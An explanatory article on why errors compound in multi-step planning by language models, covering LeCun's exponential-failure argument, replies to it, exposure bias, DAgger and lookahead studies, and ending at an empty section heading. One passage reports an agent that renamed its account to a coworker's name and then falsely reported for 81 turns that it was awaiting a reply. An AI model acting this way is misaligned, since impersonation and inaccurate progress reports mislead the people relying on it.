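# Error correction in multi-step planning by language models: why errors compound and what could stop them

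## How a next-token model plans on top of its own output

Error correction in multi-step planning is the study of how a system finds and fixes its own mistakes during a long task, before later steps depend on them. A large language model continues from the text it has already written, so if line 3 of its plan is false, line 4 builds on that error. Some researchers conclude that long plans by language models are bound to fail, while others answer that a model that can notice a mistake can also write the correction.

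A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Models that work this way are called next-token, or autoregressive, models.

Writing in this piecemeal way might look like a handicap for planning, but in principle it excludes nothing. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into next-token factors:

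P(r₁, r₂, …, r_L) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(r_L | r₁, …, r_{L−1})

Here P(r₂ | r₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The identity holds for every distribution over sequences. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that for any such distribution, including the output of a flawless planner, there is therefore a next-token predictor that can represent it. But training may not find the right factors, and small errors in them can multiply over a long text.

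A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so step 50 differs from step 1 only in the content of the context window, the text the model can take in at once. That text includes the user's request, the model's own earlier output, and anything other programs have inserted. It is in effect the working state of the computation, and a sentence the model wrote by mistake appears there in the same form as a fact the user supplied.

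Each token also gets the same amount of computation, one pass through the network's layers, whether it is a comma or the answer to a hard sum (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026, *Thinking into the Future*). The usual way around this is to use reasoning tokens. The model writes out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models needed to write out a count before saying whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a string. When they had to answer at once, they did about as well as a coin toss.

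### The agent loop and recursive planning

An agent is a model that acts as well as writes. In the commonly used ReAct loop (short for "reasoning and acting"), the model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search query or a shell command. Software called the harness executes the action and adds the result to the context as an observation, and the model then writes its next thought. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write such a run as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, and so on, where x is a state, a an action and o an observation. The state covers both the agent and its environment, and many problems begin when the agent's record of the environment stops matching the environment.

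Planning is recursive when a model plans the next step or level from its own earlier output, such as a plan, a subgoal, a summary or a reported result. The model can replan after each step, reading the history so far and choosing one more action. Or it can split a goal into subgoals, then split those, until each piece is small enough to carry out directly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, notes that a harness can fit a task of many steps into a short context window by summarizing as it goes. If the model writes those summaries, planning is again recursive, because the model works from its own account of what happened.

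According to Chen and colleagues, the choice between the two forms depends mostly on how predictable the environment is. A full plan made at the start takes little computation and is coherent as long as the environment continues to match the plan's assumptions. Replanning at every step handles surprises better but takes more computation, which is not always worthwhile. They describe a comparison on data-handling tasks with tools in which a full plan, revised only on demand, matched the accuracy of step-by-step planning with a half to a third as many tokens.

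### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on one peg, stacked by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another specified peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The solution is recursive. To move n disks from peg A to peg C, the solver moves the top n−1 disks to the spare peg B, moves the largest disk to C, then moves the n−1 disks from B onto it. Each transfer of n−1 disks is a smaller version of the same problem. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n−1) + 1 with T(1) = 1, so T(n) = 2^n − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move to C until all the others are on the spare peg. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, which made the puzzle a natural choice for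 a million-move test of language models.

Suppose there are three disks, with disk 1 the smallest, and the planner makes a single mistake at the top level. It writes "move the two smaller disks to C" instead of "to B", then follows the recursion correctly.

| Move | Correct plan | Moves left | Plan with the wrong subgoal | Moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disk 1, A to C | 6 | disk 1, A to B | 7 |
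| 2 | disk 2, A to B | 5 | disk 2, A to C | 7 |
| 3 | disk 1, C to B | 4 | disk 1, B to C | 7 |
| 4 | disk 3, A to C | 3 | disk 3, A to B | 7 |
| 5 | disk 1, B to A | 2 | disk 1, C to A | 7 |
| 6 | disk 2, B to C | 1 | disk 2, C to B | 7 |
| 7 | disk 1, A to C | 0 | disk 1, A to B | 7 |

"Moves left" counts the shortest route from the current position to the goal. Every move on the right is legal, and every one after the first makes sense given the ones before it. The complete tower ends up on the wrong peg, as far from the goal as when it started. With twenty disks, the same mistake in one line would misdirect 524,287 moves before the largest disk moved.

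An *error* is a wrong step: an illegal move, or a legal one that is off the route to the goal. Wang and colleagues, who borrow their terms from the engineering of dependable computers, distinguish the candidate cause, which they call a fault (the bad subgoal), from the deviation in the state, an error (disk 1 on B), and the violated task, a failure (the tower on the wrong peg). A *contaminated state* is one in which an earlier error is still present and later steps build on it, as in every row on the right of the table. *Recovery* is the return to a correct state, which requires noticing that something is wrong, locating it, and repairing it. After move 1, moving disk 1 from B to C puts the game back on the correct route with only one extra move, but by move 7 the mistake has added seven.

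A process is *stable* if deviations shrink or stay bounded as steps are added, and *unstable* if they grow or are never removed. On the right of the table, the gap between the moves left and the moves that should be left is one after the first move, two after the second, and seven at the end. A solver that recalculated the shortest route from the actual board before each move would need one extra move after the same first mistake, whether the tower had three disks or twenty. Recovery is easy in Hanoi because any legal move can be undone, unlike a payment.

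The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If a solver that never corrects itself gets one move in a thousand wrong regardless of what came before, its hazard is constant at 0.001. If the growing transcript makes it harder to keep track of the disks, the hazard rises. If the solver picks up the puzzle's pattern of moves as it goes, the hazard falls. Researchers disagree about which of these describes real agents, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the evidence usually cited cannot settle the question.

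In an *open loop*, the plan runs without anyone checking the results. The model writes all seven moves, then a robot arm carries them out. If the arm accidentally drops disk 1 on B, the next instruction (disk 2 from A to B) is illegal and the rest of the list is useless. In a *closed loop*, the model sees the real board after each move, before it chooses the next one. A model that reads only its own list of past moves is still in an open loop.

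A closed loop makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It kept receiving observations during those turns, and two of them contained evidence of its mistake, but it never stopped to check.

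### Output order, lookahead and repair

A language model outputs one token at a time by construction. This does not by itself mean that the model cannot look ahead or repair mistakes, but arguments about whether language models can plan tend not to separate these three claims.

Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that next-token training is myopic and so makes deliberation across tokens essentially impossible. A commenter, hmys, replied that this is wrong about how transformers, the standard architecture, are trained. Later positions in a transformer use the internal results of earlier ones through attention. When training corrects a bad prediction at token 100, it therefore also adjusts the computation at token 1, which pushes the network to prepare things there that only become useful much later. Wyeth accepted this and amended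 the post, while still doubting that such training encourages several steps of deliberation about the user's actual question. A second commenter, williawa, pointed out that even so, a chain of computation inside the network can be no longer than the number of layers, however long the text grows, so a longer chain has to pass through written tokens.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) had already tested hmys's mechanism in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They trained some transformers normally and others with the backward flow of gradients to earlier positions cut. On an artificial task designed to reward preparation, normal training brought the error down to 0.016 in one setting. Without the backward flow, the error stayed at 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero. On ordinary language, cutting the flow hurt a small model like GPT-2 only slightly,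 and the harm became noticeable only in larger models, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. So transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens, though small language models mostly don't.

The best-known evidence of lookahead comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The second line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a different sentence ending in "green". Across 25 poems, the injected word ended the line in 70% of cases. In the couplet where they varied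 the position of the intervention, it had an effect only at the line break. The team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

This causal evidence is stronger than showing that future words can be decoded from a model's activity, but it concerns one model and one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

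Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard and got more modest results from open models. They say a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Qwen-3 models do this at very short range. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" where it would otherwise write "a", consistently at 14 billion parameters but inconsistently at smaller sizes. In couplets, even the larger models often represented a rhyme in advance but showed no sign of using it to choose the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports more encouraging results, in which probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) predict the coming rhyme at the line break more accurately as models grow. But Hanna and Ameisen's objection to such probes seems right,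 since one could also predict the future tokens of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, without that model doing anything we would call planning.

Models don't seem able to do exact calculations over many steps by lookahead. Xu and colleagues probed models during the digit-counting task and could not read the final answer from the internal state until the model had counted the last digit. Probe accuracy stayed around 50% until then, and then jumped above 90%. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when models generated random samples, their preparation for future tokens weakened sharply with distance but grew stronger as their own output accumulated in the context. This bears directly on contamination, because the model seems to pick up part of its plan from what it has already written. A model solving Hanoi may well prepare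 its next move or two, but these results don't suggest that it holds all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle before it starts.

A next-token model cannot delete a token, but it can repair a mistake by writing that disk 1 belongs on C and moving it there. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model may have learned a good plan and only slip in executing it, in which case a program that checks the steps and backtracks could still recover the plan. Early evidence on how often agents correct themselves in practice is discouraging. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, signs of the mistake appeared in the transcript before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases the agents did not act on the signs. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fixed the mistake. These figures need some care because a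 language model did the annotation. They also do not measure how often repair works, because a sample of failures leaves out the runs that an agent rescued.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers three domains where long-horizon agents are already in use. It attributes their failures to an inability to see their own errors, and proposes that an outside signal could help them recover. The wrong subgoal in the Hanoi example is a similar error. One move would repair it, but every position after the mistake is legal, so only a comparison with the goal would reveal the error.

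## The argument that small errors multiply

The best-known argument that long outputs by language models must fail comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. He posted it on Twitter in 2023, in a thread that the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, drew it as a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside. Each token the model adds has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

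1. Every step has at least some chance e of being wrong.
2. That chance does not depend on what came before.
3. No error is ever repaired.

It follows that an output of n steps is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, or less if some steps are riskier than e.

On the slide LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the thread he had granted that training can make e smaller, though never zero. The Harvard slide leaves out the premise about independence, but in an interview the same year he called it "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). His slides for a seminar at New York University in September 2025 included the premise next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

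### How far a given error rate reaches

The output is more likely wrong than right once (1 − e)^n drops below one half. This happens when n exceeds ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), which is roughly 0.693/e for small e.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at which success falls below 50% | Longest run with at least 80% success | Chance of solving ten-disk Hanoi (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 in 29,000 |
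| 99.5% | 139 | 44 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 2,231 | 90% |

Halving the error rate e doubles the length a solver can reach with the same odds of success, and cutting e to a tenth multiplies that length by ten. But any error rate above zero is too high for a long enough task. To have even odds of completing the 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, a solver can make only about one wrong move in 1.5 million on average.

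Whether a step is a move or a token matters a lot. With a 1% error rate per token, a model would get most answers longer than 69 tokens wrong, which is about 52 words at the ratio in LeCun's slides of three words to four tokens. Language models do much better than that, so either e is far below 1% per token or one of the premises is false. We can't tell which from a single success rate. If a model writes correct 10,000-token programs half the time, that fits e = 0.00007, but it also fits many other explanations. Testing the formula requires measuring how the success rate falls as length grows.

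### Independence

Independence matters less than LeCun's caveat suggests. Let h_t be the hazard at step t. If no error is ever repaired, a correct run is simply a run without a first error, and the chain rule gives its probability:

P(correct) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_n)

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. LeCun's formula requires only that the hazard stay constant as a clean run gets longer. If the hazard varies but never drops below some floor e, then (1 − e)^n is still an upper limit on the chance of an error-free run. Bachmann and Nagarajan set up the argument this way, with an error rate of about ε at every position given that all earlier tokens are correct.

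If the hazard keeps falling, the chance that a run stays correct can shrink much more slowly. Suppose the hazard at step t is 0.1/t, which is 10% at the first step, 5% at the second and 0.1% at the hundredth. The run then has a 47% chance of being correct after 1,000 steps and about a 24% chance after a million.

Dependence can also work against the model, because earlier errors seem to make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a recurrence in which the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate on a clean run and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate at step 100 would be 2.7 times the rate at step 1. These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper does not fit the recurrence to any model. The increase matters when a task can survive the first error. If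 LeCun's third premise holds, it does no extra harm, because the first error has already ruined the run.

Next-token training also does not necessarily make errors compound. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats the idea that this is a fundamental limitation as speculation, and cites a proof that standard training can avoid amplifying errors entirely. The proof assumes that some model in the class being trained matches the true process exactly, which seems unlikely for human language.

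### What counts as an error

Most tokens in a written Hanoi move are harmless. A solver can write "shift" for "move" without consequence, but not "B" for "C". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) builds on this by giving k "key" tokens one error rate and the remaining n − k tokens a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have a 0.001% error rate, the text has an 81% chance of being correct. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

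This reply to LeCun is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the difference comes from the lower average error rate. A uniform rate with the same average, about 0.02%, also gives 81%. The shape of the curve changes only if the share of key tokens falls as texts get longer. If a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, success still decays exponentially, just more slowly. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) makes a related point, that performance collapses as compositional depth (how many results build on one another) grows, rather than with the raw number of tokens. It cites experiments by Dziri and colleagues that also appear on LeCun's slide.

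Most tasks also have many correct outputs. LeCun's tree allows for this, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal version does not, because it requires an exact match with a single right answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, instead measures the output's distance from the target in a way that doesn't count a paraphrase as an error. If each step has at least a chance ε of taking the output too far from the target, an output of L tokens fails with probability at least 1 − exp(−εL). (Majumdar writes the condition as "at most ε", but a flawless model would satisfy that, so the result needs "at least".) Small deviations can also make later ones more likely, and the probability of success then falls faster than exponentially. The exponential bound therefore holds even when many outputs count as correct. But under this definition a deviation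 counts as an error only when it gives the output a meaning from which the model can't get back to the target, so the argument depends on whether models can get back.

### Whether errors are permanent

If every token has to be right, no later token can save a text with a mistake in it. If only the final answer has to be right, a text with a wrong line that is later withdrawn can still be correct, so the wrong line didn't take it out of LeCun's tree. The third premise is then true by definition, because a text leaves the tree only when no continuation could make it correct. But e is now the chance of an irreversible mistake, and we can learn little about that from how often models make ordinary mistakes. In Hanoi, this e is zero until the solver runs out of moves, since it can undo any legal move. I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from using the rate of ordinary mistakes for e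 while treating those mistakes as irreversible.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that errors are permanent. This strong assumption, which it calls monotonicity, is that extending two sequences never brings them closer together. The paper suggests measuring distance for code by counting failed tests, but a Python program can define a function incorrectly, redefine it correctly further down, and pass every test.

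*Beyond Exponential Decay* credits the objection to the writer Gwern, who raised it in 2023. A model that reasons step by step sometimes writes a wrong answer and then corrects it. The probability of error rises and then falls, which would be impossible if it could only accumulate. These cases refute the claim that errors are always permanent, but they don't show how often models recover.

Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tested a Llama 3 model by planting the false statement that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. Sometimes the model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. At other times it said Zuckerberg was the head of yet another company. This example is a single prompt without a success rate, but it shows that the same model can either withdraw a false statement or build on it.

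Fridman had put a similar objection to LeCun, asking whether the training data might exert a "gravitational pull towards the truth". LeCun disagreed, replying that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the space of possible prompts is so large that a model will always be given some that resemble nothing in its training. That is a reason to expect a high error rate on unusual prompts, which supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that a model will stay wrong after making an error.

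A better argument for LeCun's conclusion does not assume that errors are permanent. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the model and human writers, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from theirs. The probability that human writers would produce a typical n-token text from the model is about exp(−nD) times the probability that the model would produce it. However small D is, a long enough output becomes a kind of text that people rarely write, so the model saw few examples in training of how to continue it. This happens when a model annotating a chess game claims a capture that never happened, because chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake.

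But improbable text need not be wrong. Suppose human writers choose each of two synonyms half the time, and the model chooses one of them 60% of the time. After 1,000 such choices, a typical text from the model is more than 500 million times less probable as human writing than as the model's, even though it contains no errors. The divergence argument therefore also needs experimental evidence that models do badly on unfamiliar text.

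### A proposed test

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes to settle the matter by measuring how often language models succeed at different output lengths when they work with a hard verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean. He would then compare how well three mathematical models fit the results: a constant success rate, LeCun's formula, and a two-state process in which a run that has gone off course has some chance of recovering at each step. If the process with recovery fits better, he writes, the formula is still algebraically correct but is false as a model of the systems people run. The useful comparison would then be between language models with and without a verifier, rather than between language models and some other architecture.

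The May 2026 post describes the test but reports no measurements, and the follow-up draft from June reports none either. In the draft, Miranda calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem" and guesses that the leading laboratories have simply reduced e with more data, more computation and heavier training. His evidence is that people had to supervise nearly every step in 2022, whereas runs of many steps are routine in 2026. We would see the same change if models had become better at recovering from errors, so this evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

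### What a model can express and what it learns

LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and that problems come only from chaining many predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan think he overlooks a worse problem, that a model may never learn to plan even if it can express any plan.

Their example is a star-shaped graph, with d paths leading out from a central start node and the goal at the end of one of them. The model gets the edges in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. It is trained with teacher-forcing, which means it predicts each node while seeing the correct nodes before it. Almost every node is then easy to predict, because the model only has to look up the edge leaving the previous node. Only the first node after the center requires looking ahead to the goal. Once the model has learned this shortcut for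 the easy nodes, training on them no longer helps it learn to find the first one.

The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about one time in d, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed the path from that node to its end. Training on the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start, largely removed the problem. The largest model was GPT-2 large, so the results show one way next-token training can fail, but not how often current models fail this way.

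With five paths, the error rate in this puzzle is 80% at one token and close to zero at the others. Errors don't accumulate, and making the later steps more reliable would not help. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no outside program could salvage a plan from such a model. That seems slightly too strong for their puzzle. With d paths, a program that rejected every path with the wrong ending would need only d attempts on average. But the program would then be doing the planning, and if a task had m such choices in a row and a check only at the end, the program would need d^m attempts on average.

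### LeCun's alternative and his current position

LeCun's proposed redesign would choose a whole answer before putting any of it into words. In his Harvard slides, one module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what state would follow from an imagined series of actions. Cost functions measure how far the result is from the goal and whether it violates any safety constraints, and the system searches for actions that minimize these costs. For prediction, he proposes a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and leaves out details such as individual pixels.

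LeCun explained to Fridman how this would work for text. An energy-based model takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a single number, which is near zero if the answer is good and larger if it is bad. The system uses gradient descent to adjust an abstract representation of the answer until the number is low. A simple autoregressive decoder then turns the representation into text, so the system still writes one token at a time, but only after the search has finished. He regards it as a very wasteful version of the same search to generate many answers with a language model and keep the best.

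Judging whole answers can require a lot of computation. Miranda points out that to turn its scores into probabilities, a next-token model sums over V possible tokens at each of T positions, or V × T terms in total, whereas an energy-based model would have to sum over all V^T sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of ten, that is 500,000 terms against about 10^47. A system that only searches for a low-energy answer can skip this sum, but the most obvious way to train it requires the sum.

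It isn't clear that a world model avoids compounding errors either. As Sawtell-Rickson objects, it makes prediction errors too, and in LeCun's design each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. LeCun's answer is partly to shorten the chain of predictions. For example, a higher level plans a trip from New York to Paris in a few large steps and leaves the details to lower levels. He also equates his scheme with model-predictive control, in which a controller usually carries out only the start of its plan, observes the result and plans again. A language-model agent can also run in a closed loop like this.

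LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build world models. His emphasis has since moved away from compounding. In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he mainly objected that predicting discrete tokens does not work for continuous, high-dimensional data such as video. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. But in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that the approach excels at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that most of the real world is much harder to predict. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he still considered language models a dead end as a route to human-level intelligence.

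The concession about mathematics matters because proofs and programs are long, and one wrong step can invalidate the whole thing. If small errors simply multiplied, we would expect these to be among the first tasks where language models fail.

### The formula as a baseline

None of the replies disputes the algebra, and (1 − e)^n may be close to the truth for a run of irreversible actions that nobody checks, such as a series of payments. In other cases the formula is a useful baseline. A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right on clean boards should complete the ten-disk tower 36% of the time. If it succeeds much more often, it is either repairing its mistakes or making fewer of them as it proceeds. If it succeeds much less often, its hazard is rising. Whether the hazard stays constant and whether errors are permanent are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between a model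 writing alone and the same model working with a proof checker.

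## Trained on correct text, run on its own text

The hazard can rise during a run because developers train a language model on correct text, using teacher-forcing as in the star-graph experiment, but then run it on its own output, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias or, more generally, distribution shift.

In the Tower of Hanoi, correct examples cover few of the possible positions. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so ten disks have 3^10 = 59,049 legal positions, but the shortest solution passes through only 1,024 of them. A solver trained on perfect solutions might almost never make a mistake on those 1,024 positions and still be useless on the other 58,025, and a single wrong move can take it to one of those.

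### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Roboticists encountered this problem long before it appeared in language models. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings of what the expert saw and did. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats every recorded state as a separate training example. Next-token prediction is a special case of behavior cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

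Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with average probability ε in the states the expert would reach. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Let ε_t be the policy's error rate at step t in the expert's states. These rates average ε, so they add up to εT.
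2. Until its first mistake, the policy is still in states the expert would reach. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
3. After that, it may be in states that the training never covered. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which makes T − t + 1 wrong steps, counting the first.
4. Multiplying each chance by its cost and adding up gives the expected number of wrong steps:

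ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1 ≤ T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = εT²

If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of wrong steps would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, compared with a bound of 10. The table also shows the case where the error rate is the same at every step and the first mistake makes every later step wrong.

| Steps (ε = 0.001) | Chance of a run without mistakes | Wrong steps if each mistake affects one step | Wrong steps if the first mistake ruins the rest | Upper bound εT² |
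|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Whether one mistake leads to others doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, which LeCun's formula gives, but it does affect how many steps are wrong in the other runs. A 100-step run that contains a mistake has about one wrong step on average if mistakes stay isolated, and about 51 if every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

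The bound of 10 is about twice the 4.9 in the table because ε is only an average. A policy could have a 10% chance of making an error at the first step and copy the expert perfectly otherwise. Its average error rate would still be 0.001, but its expected number of wrong steps would be 0.1 × 100 = 10. So no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

A less contrived case is a model that tracks whether a count is even or odd. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. The expected number of wrong answers is T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε), or 4.7 in the example with 100 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give this formula in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, for an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006.

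### Letting the learner make mistakes during training

The same paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training examples in the states the learner actually reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the software records the states it visits, including those it reaches by mistake.
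3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those states.
4. The learner trains again on all the examples so far, old and new.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers then keep the version that does best on a validation test. In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor learner can reach states that a better one never would.

To see what this achieves, let ε now be the learner's average error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner takes the first t steps of a run and the expert takes the rest. Having the expert take over one step earlier changes only who acts at step t. The learner's action at that step differs from the expert's with probability ε_t, and when it does, it adds at most u to the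 loss. Going from a run entirely by the expert to one entirely by the learner takes T such changes, and the ε_t average to ε, so the total loss increases by at most uεT.

If u is 1, the expected cost in the example is 0.1. If the expert needs three steps to get back on course, u is 3 and the expected cost is 0.3. In Hanoi, u is at most 2 because the expert can undo any legal move. But when a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again. DAgger therefore avoids the quadratic cost only on tasks where recovery is possible.

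The two bounds also use different error rates. A learner that has to handle its own mistakes as well as the expert's states has a harder job, so its ε may well be higher. If ε rose from 0.001 to 0.003 in the example, the expected cost with u = 1 would be 0.3, still far below 4.9. But DAgger doesn't help if no policy the learner can represent does well in the wider set of states. Ross and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

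DAgger also needs an expert that can supply the right action in unusual situations. In the experiments, the expert was a human for the racing game Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros., and DAgger did better than the earlier methods on both games.

### When ordinary training avoids the penalty

Ross and Bagnell took ε as given. In more recent theory, the size of the error after training depends on whether the model can represent the true process.

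The proof mentioned earlier, that standard training can avoid amplifying errors, is a 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* restates. Suppose the true process is one of |Π| candidate models, and the training data consist of n complete sequences. The usual training objective, the log loss, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the lowest log loss satisfies

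D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions over whole sequences differ. The length of the sequences doesn't appear in the bound. If we score outputs from 0 to 1 in any way we like, the model's average score is at most D below that of the true process. With a million candidates, 100,000 training sequences and δ = 1%, the loss in quality is at most 0.02, whether the sequences have 100 tokens or 100,000. (A real neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so these numbers only show how the bound works.)

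This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. The log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so minimizing the total token loss also minimizes the sequence loss. Longer sequences also give the model more tokens to learn from. When each step has one right answer, ε then has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/T, which keeps εT, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, about constant.

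For human language, it is more likely that none of the candidate models matches the truth, a case theorists call misspecification. This can also happen when a small model learns to copy a larger one.

A model with lower training loss can generate worse long texts. Suppose 1% of the training documents are garbled. Model A is perfect on the clean documents but gives the tokens in the garbled ones a hundredth of their true probability. Averaged over all documents, this adds 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.046 per token to its log loss. Model B is slightly off everywhere, which adds 0.04 per token. B has the lower loss, so training favors it. But A's output is right 99% of the time at any length, whereas B's small deviations accumulate until, after 1,000 tokens, almost none of its texts are typical of the process that produced the training documents.

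Rohatgi, Block and their coauthors prove in the same paper that this kind of amplification is real. If the best available model is at squared distance ε² from the truth (ε is now a distance, not an error rate), training with log loss can end up with one at about ε²H, where H is the sequence length. They also ask whether a different method could avoid the factor H:

- In principle, yes. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator brings the factor down to a constant. It compares every candidate with every other over whole sequences, which is impractical for large models.
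- Modified log losses can make the factor H reliable, apart from logarithmic terms, where plain log loss sometimes does much worse. One modification requires the expert's own token probabilities, which are available when a small model learns from a large one.
- Any objective that adds up separate losses for each token has cases where the factor is at least proportional to H.
- For a simple class of models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can bring the factor far below H, assuming that a standard conjecture in cryptography holds. ("Far below" here means slower than any power of H.)

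The third result covers some methods that train on the learner's own states, including a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step. But in the case used to prove it, the best model's squared distance from the truth is only 2^−H. At 100 tokens, multiplying that by 100 still leaves a negligible error, so the theorem on its own is weak evidence about practice. The distances also measure the worst possible loss over all ways of scoring the output, so a large distance may reflect text that is statistically unusual but not wrong, as with the synonyms in the divergence argument.

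### Measuring the effect of earlier errors

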